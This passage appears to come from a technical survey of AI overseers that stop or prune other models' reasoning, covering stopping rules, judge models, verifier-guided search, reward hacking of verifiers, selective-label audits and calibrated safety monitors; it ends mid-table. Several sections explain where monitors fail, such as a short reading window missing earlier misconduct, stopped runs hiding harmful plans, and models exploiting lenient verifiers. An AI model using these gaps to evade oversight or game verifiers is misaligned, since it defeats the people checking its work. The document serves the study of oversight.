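Nguyen and colleagues used different reasoning models and retrained TERMINATOR for each. They trained it only on maths problems, while Nagle and colleagues had used maths, code and science. Nguyen and colleagues also used a simpler search to find the stopping points in the training traces, and ran the classifier every 16 tokens instead of at every token.

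The narrower training data could explain the poor results on coding and factual questions. It explains the maths and science results less convincingly, because three of the five benchmarks in that group are maths problems, and the fall is so large that it almost certainly includes many of them. Nagle and colleagues also found the opposite error from the audit, where TERMINATOR mostly stopped too soon. When they trained it on one kind of task and tested it on another, it often stopped later than on familiar tasks, and a version trained only on code left the science traces at 96% of their full length. Nguyen and colleagues did not test which change was responsible for the poor results. Anyone using such a component as an overseer would have to test it again on their own model and tasks.

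### When repeated answers agree

Agreement among a model's trial answers seems like a natural sign that it has finished reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (September 2026), Mo, Zhao and Geng tested 3,520 stopping rules based on such agreement. The rules differed in how many recent answers were compared (from 1 to 30), what share had to agree (60%, 80% or all), how often the model was asked for an answer, and how early it could be stopped. Mo and colleagues replayed recorded traces from two models on three sets of competition maths problems, with three runs of each model on each set.

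The tests used three standards fixed in advance, each with a limit on lost accuracy and a minimum saving in tokens, counting those spent on trial answers. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 test settings. No agreement rule met any standard, but DEER, which uses confidence instead of agreement, met all three.

| Standard | Largest accuracy loss | Smallest saving | Loss of the best agreement rule with that saving | DEER's result |
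|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 2.66 points | 0.33 points lost, 28.2% saved |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.17 points | 1.03 points lost, 29.6% saved |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.75 points lost, 31.9% saved |

How far the rules fell short depends partly on how the results are averaged. Mo and colleagues gave each of the 18 settings equal weight, although some contained only six or eight problems. When they pooled all the problems, the best rule only just missed the conservative standard. No rule passed under either method, and the pattern was nearly the same on new problems and two new models. On the problems set aside for training, 478 rules met at least one standard, so a study that used only those problems could have reached the opposite conclusion.

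Agreement between answers fails as a stopping rule because a model will answer whenever the system asks, even if it has not worked out an answer. On one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row, and a rule that needed three matching answers would have stopped it at 256 tokens. When allowed to continue, it reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 traces from one model, answers at the first such agreement were right 50.5% of the time (an average commitment of about 0.5), but the same traces run to the end were right 90.7% of the time (an average verdict of about 0.9).

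Mo and colleagues checked this explanation by asking for the answer in two different wordings at the same point of the same trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace but only 16% of the time in the final third, so early answers depended heavily on the wording. Two people also labelled 134 cases where a rule had stopped the reasoning on a wrong answer, and found that the model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

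Requiring longer runs of matching answers made the stops more reliable but lost most of the token saving. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops settled on an answer that the model would later have dropped. There were 216 such stops in traces that finished within their token limit. Without the stop, the model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 cases, exchanged one wrong answer for another in 45, and dropped a right answer for a wrong one in 16. Requiring 30 matching answers lowered the share of such stops to 7.2%, but the saving fell to 8%.

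Agreement is better evidence when it comes from separate attempts, because an error in one may not appear in the others. Trial answers from a single trace share nearly all of their reasoning, so they tend to be wrong together. Agreement may still be useful alongside another signal. PUMA, which checks whether to stop only after the reasoning has become redundant, removed about a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy in its designers' tests. In the November audit, however, it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on maths and science from 80.2% to 65.1%.

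DEER measures confidence at turning points, while the agreement rules check for agreement at other points. Mo and colleagues tested these two differences separately and together. With the accuracy loss held to one point, the best agreement rule saved 0.2% of the tokens. Moving the agreement checks to DEER's turning points raised the saving to 3.9%, measuring confidence at the original points raised it to 13.9%, and making both changes raised it to 28.3%. Switching to confidence increased the saving more than moving the checks did, and only the switch to confidence reduced the accuracy loss at a given saving.

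DEER's results elsewhere are much less consistent. In tests by Nagle and colleagues, it lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across maths, coding and science from 77.4% to 57.3%. When Mo and colleagues reproduced DEER's original form on the same model, accuracy rose by 0.8 points. They tested only maths, but that does not explain the whole difference, because DEER also lost 11 points in Nagle and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, which both groups used. Implementation details seem to matter as much as the choice of signal. Some researchers add statistical guarantees to such thresholds, but a guarantee holds only under the conditions it was calibrated for.

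### A separate model as the judge

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the combined role more directly by letting Jev both stop other models' reasoning traces and choose the answer. They tested seven reasoning models on each of five sets of multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and general knowledge, for 35 combinations. Jev saw the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace.

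Jev first had to answer from traces cut off at a fixed limit of 1,500 tokens. Its average accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.7% when the reasoning models had to answer from their own unfinished work and 76.9% when they reasoned to the end. The estimated cost was about a third of a full run. But Jev also scored 68.0% from the questions alone. Much of its success therefore came from knowing the answers, which is a different skill from recognising when another model has reasoned enough.

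In the adaptive versions, Jev also checked the trace as it grew. One rule stopped the reasoning when Jev's confidence in an option passed a threshold and its choice matched the one at the previous check. Another used two further estimates, of whether the reasoning had settled on an answer and whether more thinking was likely to change it. The second estimate comes close to measuring the gap between commitment and verdict, although a change could make the answer better or worse. The two rules did about equally well, saving 68.8% and 68.7% of the cost of full reasoning and losing 0.42 and 0.61 points of accuracy.

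Those savings no longer look large when compared with a simple token cap, which uses no judge to monitor the reasoning as it develops. Wang and colleagues tuned a fixed limit for each combination of model and question set on some of the questions, then tested it on the rest. When a trace reached the limit, Jev answered.

| Method | Saving compared with full reasoning | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
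| Tuned cap, all questions | 63.3% | 0.13 points |
| Best adaptive rule for each combination, all questions | 71.3% | 0.58 points |
| Tuned cap, GPQA only | 38.6% | 0.83 points |
| Best adaptive rule for each combination, GPQA only | 59.6% | 2.59 points |

The cap alone achieved most of the saving. Adaptive stopping added 8 percentage points to the saving and lowered accuracy by another 0.45 points. Jev stopped only 27.3% of the runs, while the cap ended 37.9% and the rest finished naturally. The extra saving came mainly from the two sets of harder science and general questions, including GPQA, where the accuracy loss was also larger. To see how much of the GPQA loss came from stopping early, Wang and colleagues kept the token limits from the adaptive version but turned off the early stops. The loss fell from 2.59 points to 1.35, so the early stops accounted for about half of it.

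These studies measure whether answers are correct and how much compute they use, but not whether an overseer detects unsafe conduct. Under a fixed cap, Jev sees only about the last 1,000 tokens. This had little effect on its choice of answer, since accuracy was almost the same when it read the whole trace up to a 1,500-token cut. A safety monitor with the same window could miss earlier misconduct.

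A separate judge should also be compared with simply using a cheaper model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on its own at a low reasoning setting. They compared it with the reasoning models plus Jev at the 1,500-token limit, on the questions that had results for both. Luna cost less in all 28 comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18.

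## What happens when a verifier decides which lines of reasoning continue?

A stopping rule decides how long a single trace runs. In verifier-guided search, the overseen model develops several traces at once, and a verifier repeatedly decides which of them continue. The most common form is beam search. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, ran it with these settings, among others:

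1. The overseen model has four unfinished traces and writes four possible next steps for each, which makes 16 candidates.
2. A process reward model scores all 16.
3. The search keeps the four candidates with the highest scores and discards the other 12.
4. The loop repeats until the traces reach final answers, and the verifier's scores decide which answer to return.

When a verifier discards a reasoning trace, that trace gets no more compute, so scoring traces also allocates compute among them. No score threshold separates the two roles, because whether a trace continues depends on how its rivals score. If the search keeps four traces, one that scores 0.8 continues if it ranks fourth and ends if it ranks fifth. Experiments on guided search are therefore direct evidence about what happens when a model both oversees another and controls its compute, although nearly all these experiments use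 problems with known answers and measure only correctness.

The main alternative is best-of-N, which *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares with beam search. The model writes N complete answers independently and the verifier then picks one, so the verifier has no influence on compute. It can still pick a wrong answer, but every trace is complete, so someone else can read or rescore it.

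Ranking answers after they are complete fails when none of them is right. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (Li and Xu, 2027) describes a policy that uses the answers so far to choose whether to stop, sample again or get one answer from a different model. Removing the option to use the other model lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 80.3% to 59.9%. Guided search addresses the same problem within one model by giving more compute to a promising start that the model seldom produces.

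### How pruning errors accumulate

Suppose only one path leads to the right answer, and the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly discarding it at each step. The path's chance of surviving ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over 20 steps, it is about 36%. For a 90% chance of surviving 20 steps, the verifier's error rate would have to be about 0.5% per step. In best-of-N, the verifier chooses only once, so its errors cannot build up across steps.

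A second good path helps a lot if the verifier's errors are independent. If the search always holds two good paths and has a 5% chance of losing each one at every step, it loses both at the same step only 0.25% of the time, and it still has a good path after ten steps about 98% of the time. But similar traces tend to get similar scores, so the verifier may well discard both good paths together.

Early scores are also less reliable than late ones. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how closely a process reward model's scores tracked whether the answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 got 72.7% right and the best version of beam search got 71.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Beam search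 also generated many more tokens. A method that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished trace got only 46.0%.

Yu, Li and Wang looked for the step at which searches went wrong in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They had the model complete each unfinished trace several times and counted the trace as viable if any completion was right. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written at least one viable trace at some step, but the verifier had discarded every viable one.

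These losses grew with the size of the search. When search and plain sampling each produced one complete trace, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead on grade-school problems. When each produced 32, search was about 5 points behind on those problems and nearly 30 points behind on competition problems. Search generated eight candidates for each one it kept, so it fell behind despite using more compute. These figures count a problem as solved if any of the traces is right, which favours plain sampling, because a real system still has to identify the correct trace.

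A verifier can also correct steps instead of discarding traces. In *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier comments on each step, and the model reads the latest comment before it continues. If the model makes an error with probability ε at each step and the verifier misses a share δ of those errors, the chance of an error-free trace over T steps is (1 − εδ)^T. With a 5% error rate and a verifier that misses one error in five, a ten-step trace is error-free 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the verifier. The formula assumes that the verifier almost never objects to a correct step. Such objections are the harmful mistake in beam search, but here the trace continues after one.

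### Why a harder search can choose worse traces

A trace can get a high score because it is good or because the verifier has overrated it. The more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is that the verifier happens to overrate a wrong one by enough for it to win. Researchers call this selection of high-scoring but wrong traces over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a verifier can usefully compare. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between a right trace and a wrong one, and σ the typical size of the verifier's errors. The largest useful pool is about

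1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

If the quality difference is 0.2 and the typical error is also 0.2, the limit is between two and three candidates. Halving the error to 0.1 raises the limit to about eight, and halving it again to 0.05 raises the limit to nearly 3,000. A modest improvement in the verifier can therefore help far more than a wider search.

The formula is cautious because it assumes that a larger pool adds only wrong traces. If the mix of right and wrong traces stays the same, random errors of this kind cannot make a single choice worse on average, since a trace with a higher score is still more likely to be right. Results then get worse only if the verifier overrates particular kinds of wrong trace, so that the highest scores go to bad ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately created this situation by distorting a reward model's top scores, and the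 true quality of the chosen response eventually fell as the number of samples grew.

Dalal and colleagues tested two ways of scoring reasoning traces on 5,975 questions from ten subjects: perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds its own text, and a process reward model. With perplexity, widening the beam from one trace to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With the process reward model, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They did not test wider beams, so the experiment does not show at what width the process reward model would have stopped helping.

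One remedy is to subtract a penalty from uncertain scores, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-N. Scoring too harshly is also the safer error in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit verifiers that scored too generously, while overly harsh ones only weakened the training signal. Harsh scoring is riskier in beam search, where a low score for the only good trace ends it.

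### Keeping traces that differ

In an August 2026 study, Joo and Klabjan explain how over-optimisation and pruning combine. They prove a minimum failure rate for a search that keeps only the top candidate. The search fails whenever at least one hopeless trace scores higher than every viable trace.

Suppose a search has one viable trace, which has a 50% chance of scoring below the cut-off, and each hopeless trace has a 2% chance of scoring above it. With ten hopeless traces, the verifier cuts the viable trace and continues at least one hopeless one about 9% of the time. With 50, this happens about 32% of the time. A weak overseen model makes this failure more likely because it writes fewer viable traces and more hopeless ones.

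Keeping four traces instead of one would cut the 32% to about 1%, since four hopeless traces would all have to score above the cut-off. That calculation again assumes independent errors. If the four are near-copies, one mistake by the verifier can put them all above the cut-off.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, therefore penalises similarity. It keeps the set of traces with the highest value of

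sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities).

The similarities run from 0 to 1 and cover every ordered pair of traces in the set, including each trace with itself. B reflects how large the verifier's errors might be. Suppose B is 0.2, two near-identical traces score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated trace scores 0.80. The two similar traces have a value of 1.78 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.38, and the top trace and the unrelated one have 1.70 − 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.42, so the search keeps the second pair. If similar traces get similar errors, the amount subtracted is the most by which the verifier could have overrated the set.

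They tested the method with two small language models and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. On MATH-500, the set of competition problems, ordinary beam search was often no better than best-of-N:

| Model and number of traces | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
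| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings across four sets of problems, and with 16 traces it added only 0.27% to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search. The accuracies they list give smaller relative gains, averaging 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget, or 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Much of the relative gain comes from AIME sets of only 30 problems, where a rise in accuracy from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling.

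Maximin search was also less sensitive to noise in the verifier's scores. On 100 problems, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered its accuracy by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 12.7% for ordinary search.

### Going back to an earlier step

Beam search cannot return to a trace it has discarded. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what a search gains if it can erase steps. In one example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late. These scores are useless for choosing the next step, but they show whether the previous step was a mistake, so they help only a search that can go back.

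The VGB algorithm moves at random through the tree of possible traces. Each move either adds a step or erases the last one. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the trace with that step added. The chance of erasing the last step is proportional to the verifier's score for the current trace.

Suppose the model has two equally likely next steps, with scores of 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4. If the current trace also scores 0.4, the scores are consistent, and VGB erases half the time. If the trace scores 0.8, the verifier probably overrated it, because its next steps score lower on average. VGB then erases two times in three.

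Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this stops errors from building up with length. Their strongest guarantee requires every score to be within a fixed factor of the true value and complete answers to be checked exactly. VGB's complete answers then come as close as desired to what a perfect verifier would have produced. Many mathematics and coding tasks allow an exact check, but no comparable test exists for whether a long trace was safe. Without such a check, and with errors that are small only on average, the proof guarantees only that VGB gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing.

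VGB takes a lot of compute because the number of moves grows at least with the square of the trace's length. A trace of 100 steps needs something like 10,000 moves. In small experiments, such as completing strings of brackets and writing Python test cases, VGB's outputs were closer to the intended mix than those of step-by-step selection, though VGB usually used more compute.

Unlike beam search, a tree search that keeps every branch can grow exponentially. With four continuations at each of ten steps, it could reach more than a million traces. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how many unfinished traces the search may hold at each depth, so a limit of 16 allows at most 160 over ten steps. The search extends one trace at a time, choosing by average score plus a bonus for traces it has seldom tried. Each new score also updates the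 averages of the earlier steps that led there. The search can therefore go back when a branch scores poorly, but only as far as the deepest level that is already full, so earlier mistakes can still become permanent.

| Average results with Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2% | 115,400 |
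| Width-limited search, basic version | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Width-limited search, full version | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Backtracking under a width limit accounts for most of the saving over beam search but only one point of the five-point gain in accuracy. Most of the remaining gain comes from an added rule that makes the search more varied. Whenever a trace finishes, the search deletes the unfinished traces that began the same way, which frees space for traces that begin differently. The full version also stops once enough finished traces agree on an answer.

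The verifier's quality mattered more than the search method. Without search, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.6% on four problem sets. Width-limited search with a trained process reward model raised this to 62.4%. When Llama judged its own traces, the same search reached only 45.1%, still above beam search at 42.5%.

### Guiding the steps and voting on the answers

A verifier can influence each step of a trace without being able to end the trace. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes five traces independently. At each step it proposes a continuation, which the system accepts with probability (V × Q)^α. V is the verifier's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, Q is a second estimate, of the probability that the trace will eventually succeed, and α sets how much the system relies on them. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the chance of acceptance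 is 72% when α is 1 and 19% when α is 5. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores. All five traces therefore continue to an answer, and the system returns the most common one.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared this with other uses of the same verifier on five sets of problems. The verifier's training data came from MATH, so the problems in the other sets were less like those it was trained on.

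| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five sets | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, no verifier | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Vote among 25 traces, no verifier | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote among 25 traces, weighted by score | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search on eventual success, then a vote | 79.0% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
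| Guided steps, then a vote (α = 10) | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search on step correctness used about 34 times as many tokens as a single trace and was less accurate on average, gaining almost seven points on MATH but losing eleven on ScienceQA. A step can be correct without making progress, as when the model restates the question, and a search that rewards only correctness can fill up with such steps. The advantage of guided steps depended on α. When α was 1, guided steps averaged 59.5%, about the same as the weighted vote.

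A flawed verifier helps a search most when good continuations are scarce, the problems resemble its training problems, and the search is small. In Yu and colleagues' tests, guidance helped most on problems of middling difficulty when each method produced a single complete trace. Using more compute did the most harm on hard or unfamiliar problems. In smaller tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, beam search guided by step correctness got worse on ScienceQA once it used three traces with three candidates each, but on MATH it remained competitive as compute increased. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams either failed to improve accuracy or lowered it, even for the larger reasoning models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

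### When the score includes safety

Over-optimisation can also affect a verifier that checks for danger. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model controls a simulated robot arm and proposes several short movement sequences at a time. A verifier predicts the outcome of each in a physics simulator and scores it, weighting safety and progress on the task equally. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest score. The researchers set the number of proposals, so the experiment covers judging and selection but not control of compute.

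Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's predictions. Across 60 tasks, raising the number of proposals from 1 to 75 still helped a little. The share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, violations fell to 4.5%. On some groups of tasks, the flawed verifier made a larger search more dangerous. In one group involving simulated human hands, going from 30 proposals to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the effect clearly, so they are not typical.

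A strict safety filter did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues reran the selection on saved proposals, rejecting every one that the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements selected still rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. A larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, and some of them also had the best scores for progress.

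Violations fell somewhat when the system picked among the proposals at random, with higher-scoring proposals more likely to be chosen. They fell from 9.5% to 7.2% with a verifier that overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, but only from 9.8% to 8.2% with a verifier that had noisy object positions.

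## How can a stopping rule be checked if stopped runs are never finished?

When an overseer stops a run, nobody learns what the rest of the trace would have contained. If the coding agent's overseer stops all 1,000 tasks at the halfway mark, its logs will contain no harmful plans, because the plans appear only in the second half. The logs would look the same whether the finished runs would have contained the expected 20 harmful plans or none.

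When an overseer stops only some tasks, the principal can see the tokens wasted on those it wrongly let continue. But if it wrongly stops a task, the model never writes the correction or warning sign that would have exposed the mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges do not release people at random. Researchers avoid the problem when they replay stopping rules on stored traces of finished runs, but a deployed system has no record of how the runs it stops would have ended.

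### How retraining can confirm a mistake

Collecting more of the same data does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the correct one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes.

In their example, every case would turn out well if accepted. A tenth of the cases have a feature equal to 1, and the rest have −1. The model multiplies the feature by a weight, which can't be negative, and accepts the case if the result is at least zero. The best weight is zero, because the model then accepts every case. With any positive weight, it accepts only the tenth whose feature is 1. Those cases all turn out well, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum. The other 90% are never accepted, so there are no outcomes from them to show that the weight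 is wrong.

The same thing could happen to an overseer. Suppose every coding task would succeed with more reasoning, but the overseer initially stops the 90% that involve old code. The tasks it lets finish all succeed, so retraining strengthens its preference for new code.

To correct for missing outcomes, Valdrighi and colleagues assume the worst about each one, within a range that the decision-maker considers possible. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the one that complete data would have produced, and a narrower range gives a tighter limit. The method worked well in their simulated lending tests. But a principal who knows nothing about the stopped runs has to use a range from 0% to 100%, which allows a very large error.

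Some of the missing evidence can come from other decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that when one decision-maker leaves a case without an outcome, another might have given it one. A company could run several overseers with different thresholds and assign tasks to them at random. It would still have no outcomes for the kinds of task that all of them stop.

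### Finishing some stopped runs at random

*Random completion* means finishing a randomly chosen share of the runs that the stopping rule would have stopped. The payments company Stripe faced the same problem with fraud, since it could not observe whether a payment its model blocked was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes adding randomness to the live system to evaluate the current model correctly and gather unbiased training data for the next one.

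*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which incomplete records still allow a precise estimate. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing must not depend on what it would have been. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Choosing which runs to finish by a lottery with known odds meets both conditions. If the overseer chose instead, it might respond to something in the trace that nobody had recorded, and the first condition could fail.

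Runs can have different chances of being selected to finish, as long as the principal knows those chances and weights each finished run by 1 divided by its chance. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks handle passwords. The company finishes 20% of those and 1.25% of the other 800, or about 40 and 10 runs. Each finished password task then counts as 5 tasks, and each of the others as 80. If the finished runs contain three harmful plans, all in password tasks, the estimate is 15 plans in 1,000 tasks. Without the weights, three plans in 50 runs would give an estimate of 60.

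A low chance of being finished makes the estimate unstable, because a single plan among the ordinary tasks would add 80 to it. Runs that the overseer lets continue are certain to be finished, so each counts once.

### What an audit costs

Stopping every task halfway saves the company 5,000 units. Finishing 50 of the tasks, chosen at random with equal odds, uses 250 units. If 2% of the tasks contain a harmful plan, the chance that none of the 50 does is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

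| Tasks finished | Cost | Share of the saving | Chance of at least one harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 units | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 500 units | 10% | 87% |
| 149 | 745 units | 15% | 95% |
| 228 | 1,140 units | 23% | 99% |

Finding no harmful plans in the sample is weak evidence. If 5.8% of tasks contained a harmful plan, nearly three times the assumed rate, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that 50 completed runs contained none.

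The table also assumes that the overseer recognises every harmful plan it reads. If it misses one in five, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes 186 completions instead of 149. If it recognises every plan but only 0.2% of tasks contain one, it takes 1,497 completions, which is more tasks than the company has. These numbers don't depend on how serious the harm is, so even a disaster takes many completions to audit for if it is rare. The audit can reveal plans only in the tasks it finishes, so 149 completions would reveal about three of the 20 expected plans.

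Wrong answers are usually more common than harmful plans, so they are easier to audit for. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* proposes periodically running both the stopping rule and full reasoning on a sample of traffic with known answers. The operator counts the questions that only full reasoning gets right and recalibrates the rule if their share exceeds a limit.

### Setting a threshold from complete runs

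An audit checks a stopping rule that is already in use, while risk control sets the rule's threshold beforehand. The principal runs a sample of tasks to the end, labels the results, and tries many thresholds on the finished traces. The principal then picks an efficient threshold whose error rate is below a chosen limit by a safety margin, because a threshold can look good on a small sample by luck.

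*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides a margin that keeps the average error below a set limit. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a cutoff determines which answers a model submits. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5%, the cutoff may let through at most 18 wrong answers. The method counts the next, unseen problem as one more error, which gives a bound of 19/301, or about 6.3%. This bound applies to the average over all calibration samples the principal might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a cutoff with a higher error rate.

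A method called Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the error stays below the limit with, for example, 95% confidence. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* applies it to the share of questions that a rule loses, meaning those the model would answer correctly with full reasoning but doesn't when the rule is used. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% limit, a rule passes only if it loses at most one. A rule that really loses 5% of questions would lose at most one of the 99 about 4% of the time, but two or fewer about 12% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence.

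On 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule that passed this test saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, and a fixed token cap that passed the same test saved 20.5%. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) reports larger savings with Learn-then-Test and a 10% limit. A classifier that keeps learning while the model reasons saved an average of 47.5% per problem, compared with 37.7% for a fixed classifier. The savings were near zero on many problems and near 100% on many others.

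*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. The upper one stops a run when the model is confident enough in its answer, and the lower one ends work on a problem when confidence isn't rising fast enough. Stopping at the upper threshold is an error if the answer is wrong. At the lower threshold, the error is stopping a run that would have reached the right answer later, and it is larger the more of the remaining steps would have had that answer. Measuring this second error requires complete runs.

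The guarantee is that the error stays below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For this, Wang, Suresh and colleagues add a margin to the error measured on n validation runs:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 50 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 17 percentage points. To meet a 20% error limit, a threshold must therefore have an error below 3% on those runs. With 1,000 runs, the margin falls to about 4 points.

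The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source as the validation problems, that the error only rises or only falls as a threshold is raised, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't raise the upper one's error. In practice the method is a little less strict than the theory, because the margin is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the researchers use it to choose among many.

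The test used 1,011 AIME problems and 40 random splits, each with 50 problems for validation. Thresholds chosen without the margin often exceeded the limit, while those chosen with it stayed below. The savings are plotted as curves, with no overall figure. The lower threshold added little when three-quarters of the problems were solvable, but it saved tokens at similar accuracy when at least half were unsolvable.

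Some rules aim to stop runs on questions that have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the trace. Every 250 tokens, they divide the count by the trace's length so far. For calibration, they use only answerable questions and record the highest value each trace reaches.

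If there are 199 calibration traces and the designer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly stopping an answerable question, the threshold is the 190th-smallest value. If a new answerable question resembles those in the calibration set, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 200 chance of exceeding the threshold. This guarantee requires no examples of unanswerable questions, but it doesn't ensure that the rule will stop any. In tests on 12 models, the rule stopped 49% to 75% of unanswerable questions, depending on the benchmark, and saved 41% to 70% of the tokens used on them. A second rule, based on the time between such phrases, saved 38% to 63% but has only an approximate guarantee.

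### Guarantees for a safety monitor

The CRC Monitor, presented in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), is the work closest to an overseer with safety duties. A separate verifier scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The alarm can end the run or call in a person. This is direct evidence about an overseer that judges another model and can stop it, although the alarm is meant to prevent harm, and saving compute is a side effect.

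Its main guarantee limits false alarms, which are alarms on safe outputs. One version keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability. Both need labelled outputs from the same distribution as the outputs in deployment. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that with a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught about 80% of a small Mistral model's wrong solutions in mathematics, after about 35% of the reasoning on average. Ending those runs at the alarm would save the other 65%, but Schirmer and colleagues did not measure savings directly.

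A limit on false alarms does not show how much harm the monitor catches. At the same 20% limit, the monitor flagged almost 99.5% of harmful outputs on a dataset the verifier had been specially trained for. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, it used a general safety classifier and flagged only 32%. A more complex monitor that weighs the whole history of scores flagged 54%, but much later in the conversation.

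Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit missed detections instead, which matters more for harmful plans. The calibration then uses only unsafe runs, and (missed runs + 1) / (unsafe runs + 1) must not exceed the limit. For a 5% limit, the principal needs at least 19 unsafe runs, even if the monitor misses none. In the coding example, finding 19 harmful plans would take about 950 completions. At 5 units each, these would use 4,750 of the 5,000 units saved. Researchers could write harmful examples using far fewer units, but the guarantee would then apply to harm that resembles their examples.

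Even this guarantee assumes that the monitor reads the output to the end unless it raises an alarm. If the monitor also stops runs to save compute, it can miss a plan that it would have caught with the calibrated threshold.

### When the tasks change

To test what happens when new questions differ from the calibration questions, Xie and colleagues calibrated several signals in nearly the same way on grade-school arithmetic, then measured how often each one wrongly stopped answerable questions from four other sets. Of the four, GSM-MC is the closest to the calibration questions.

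| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
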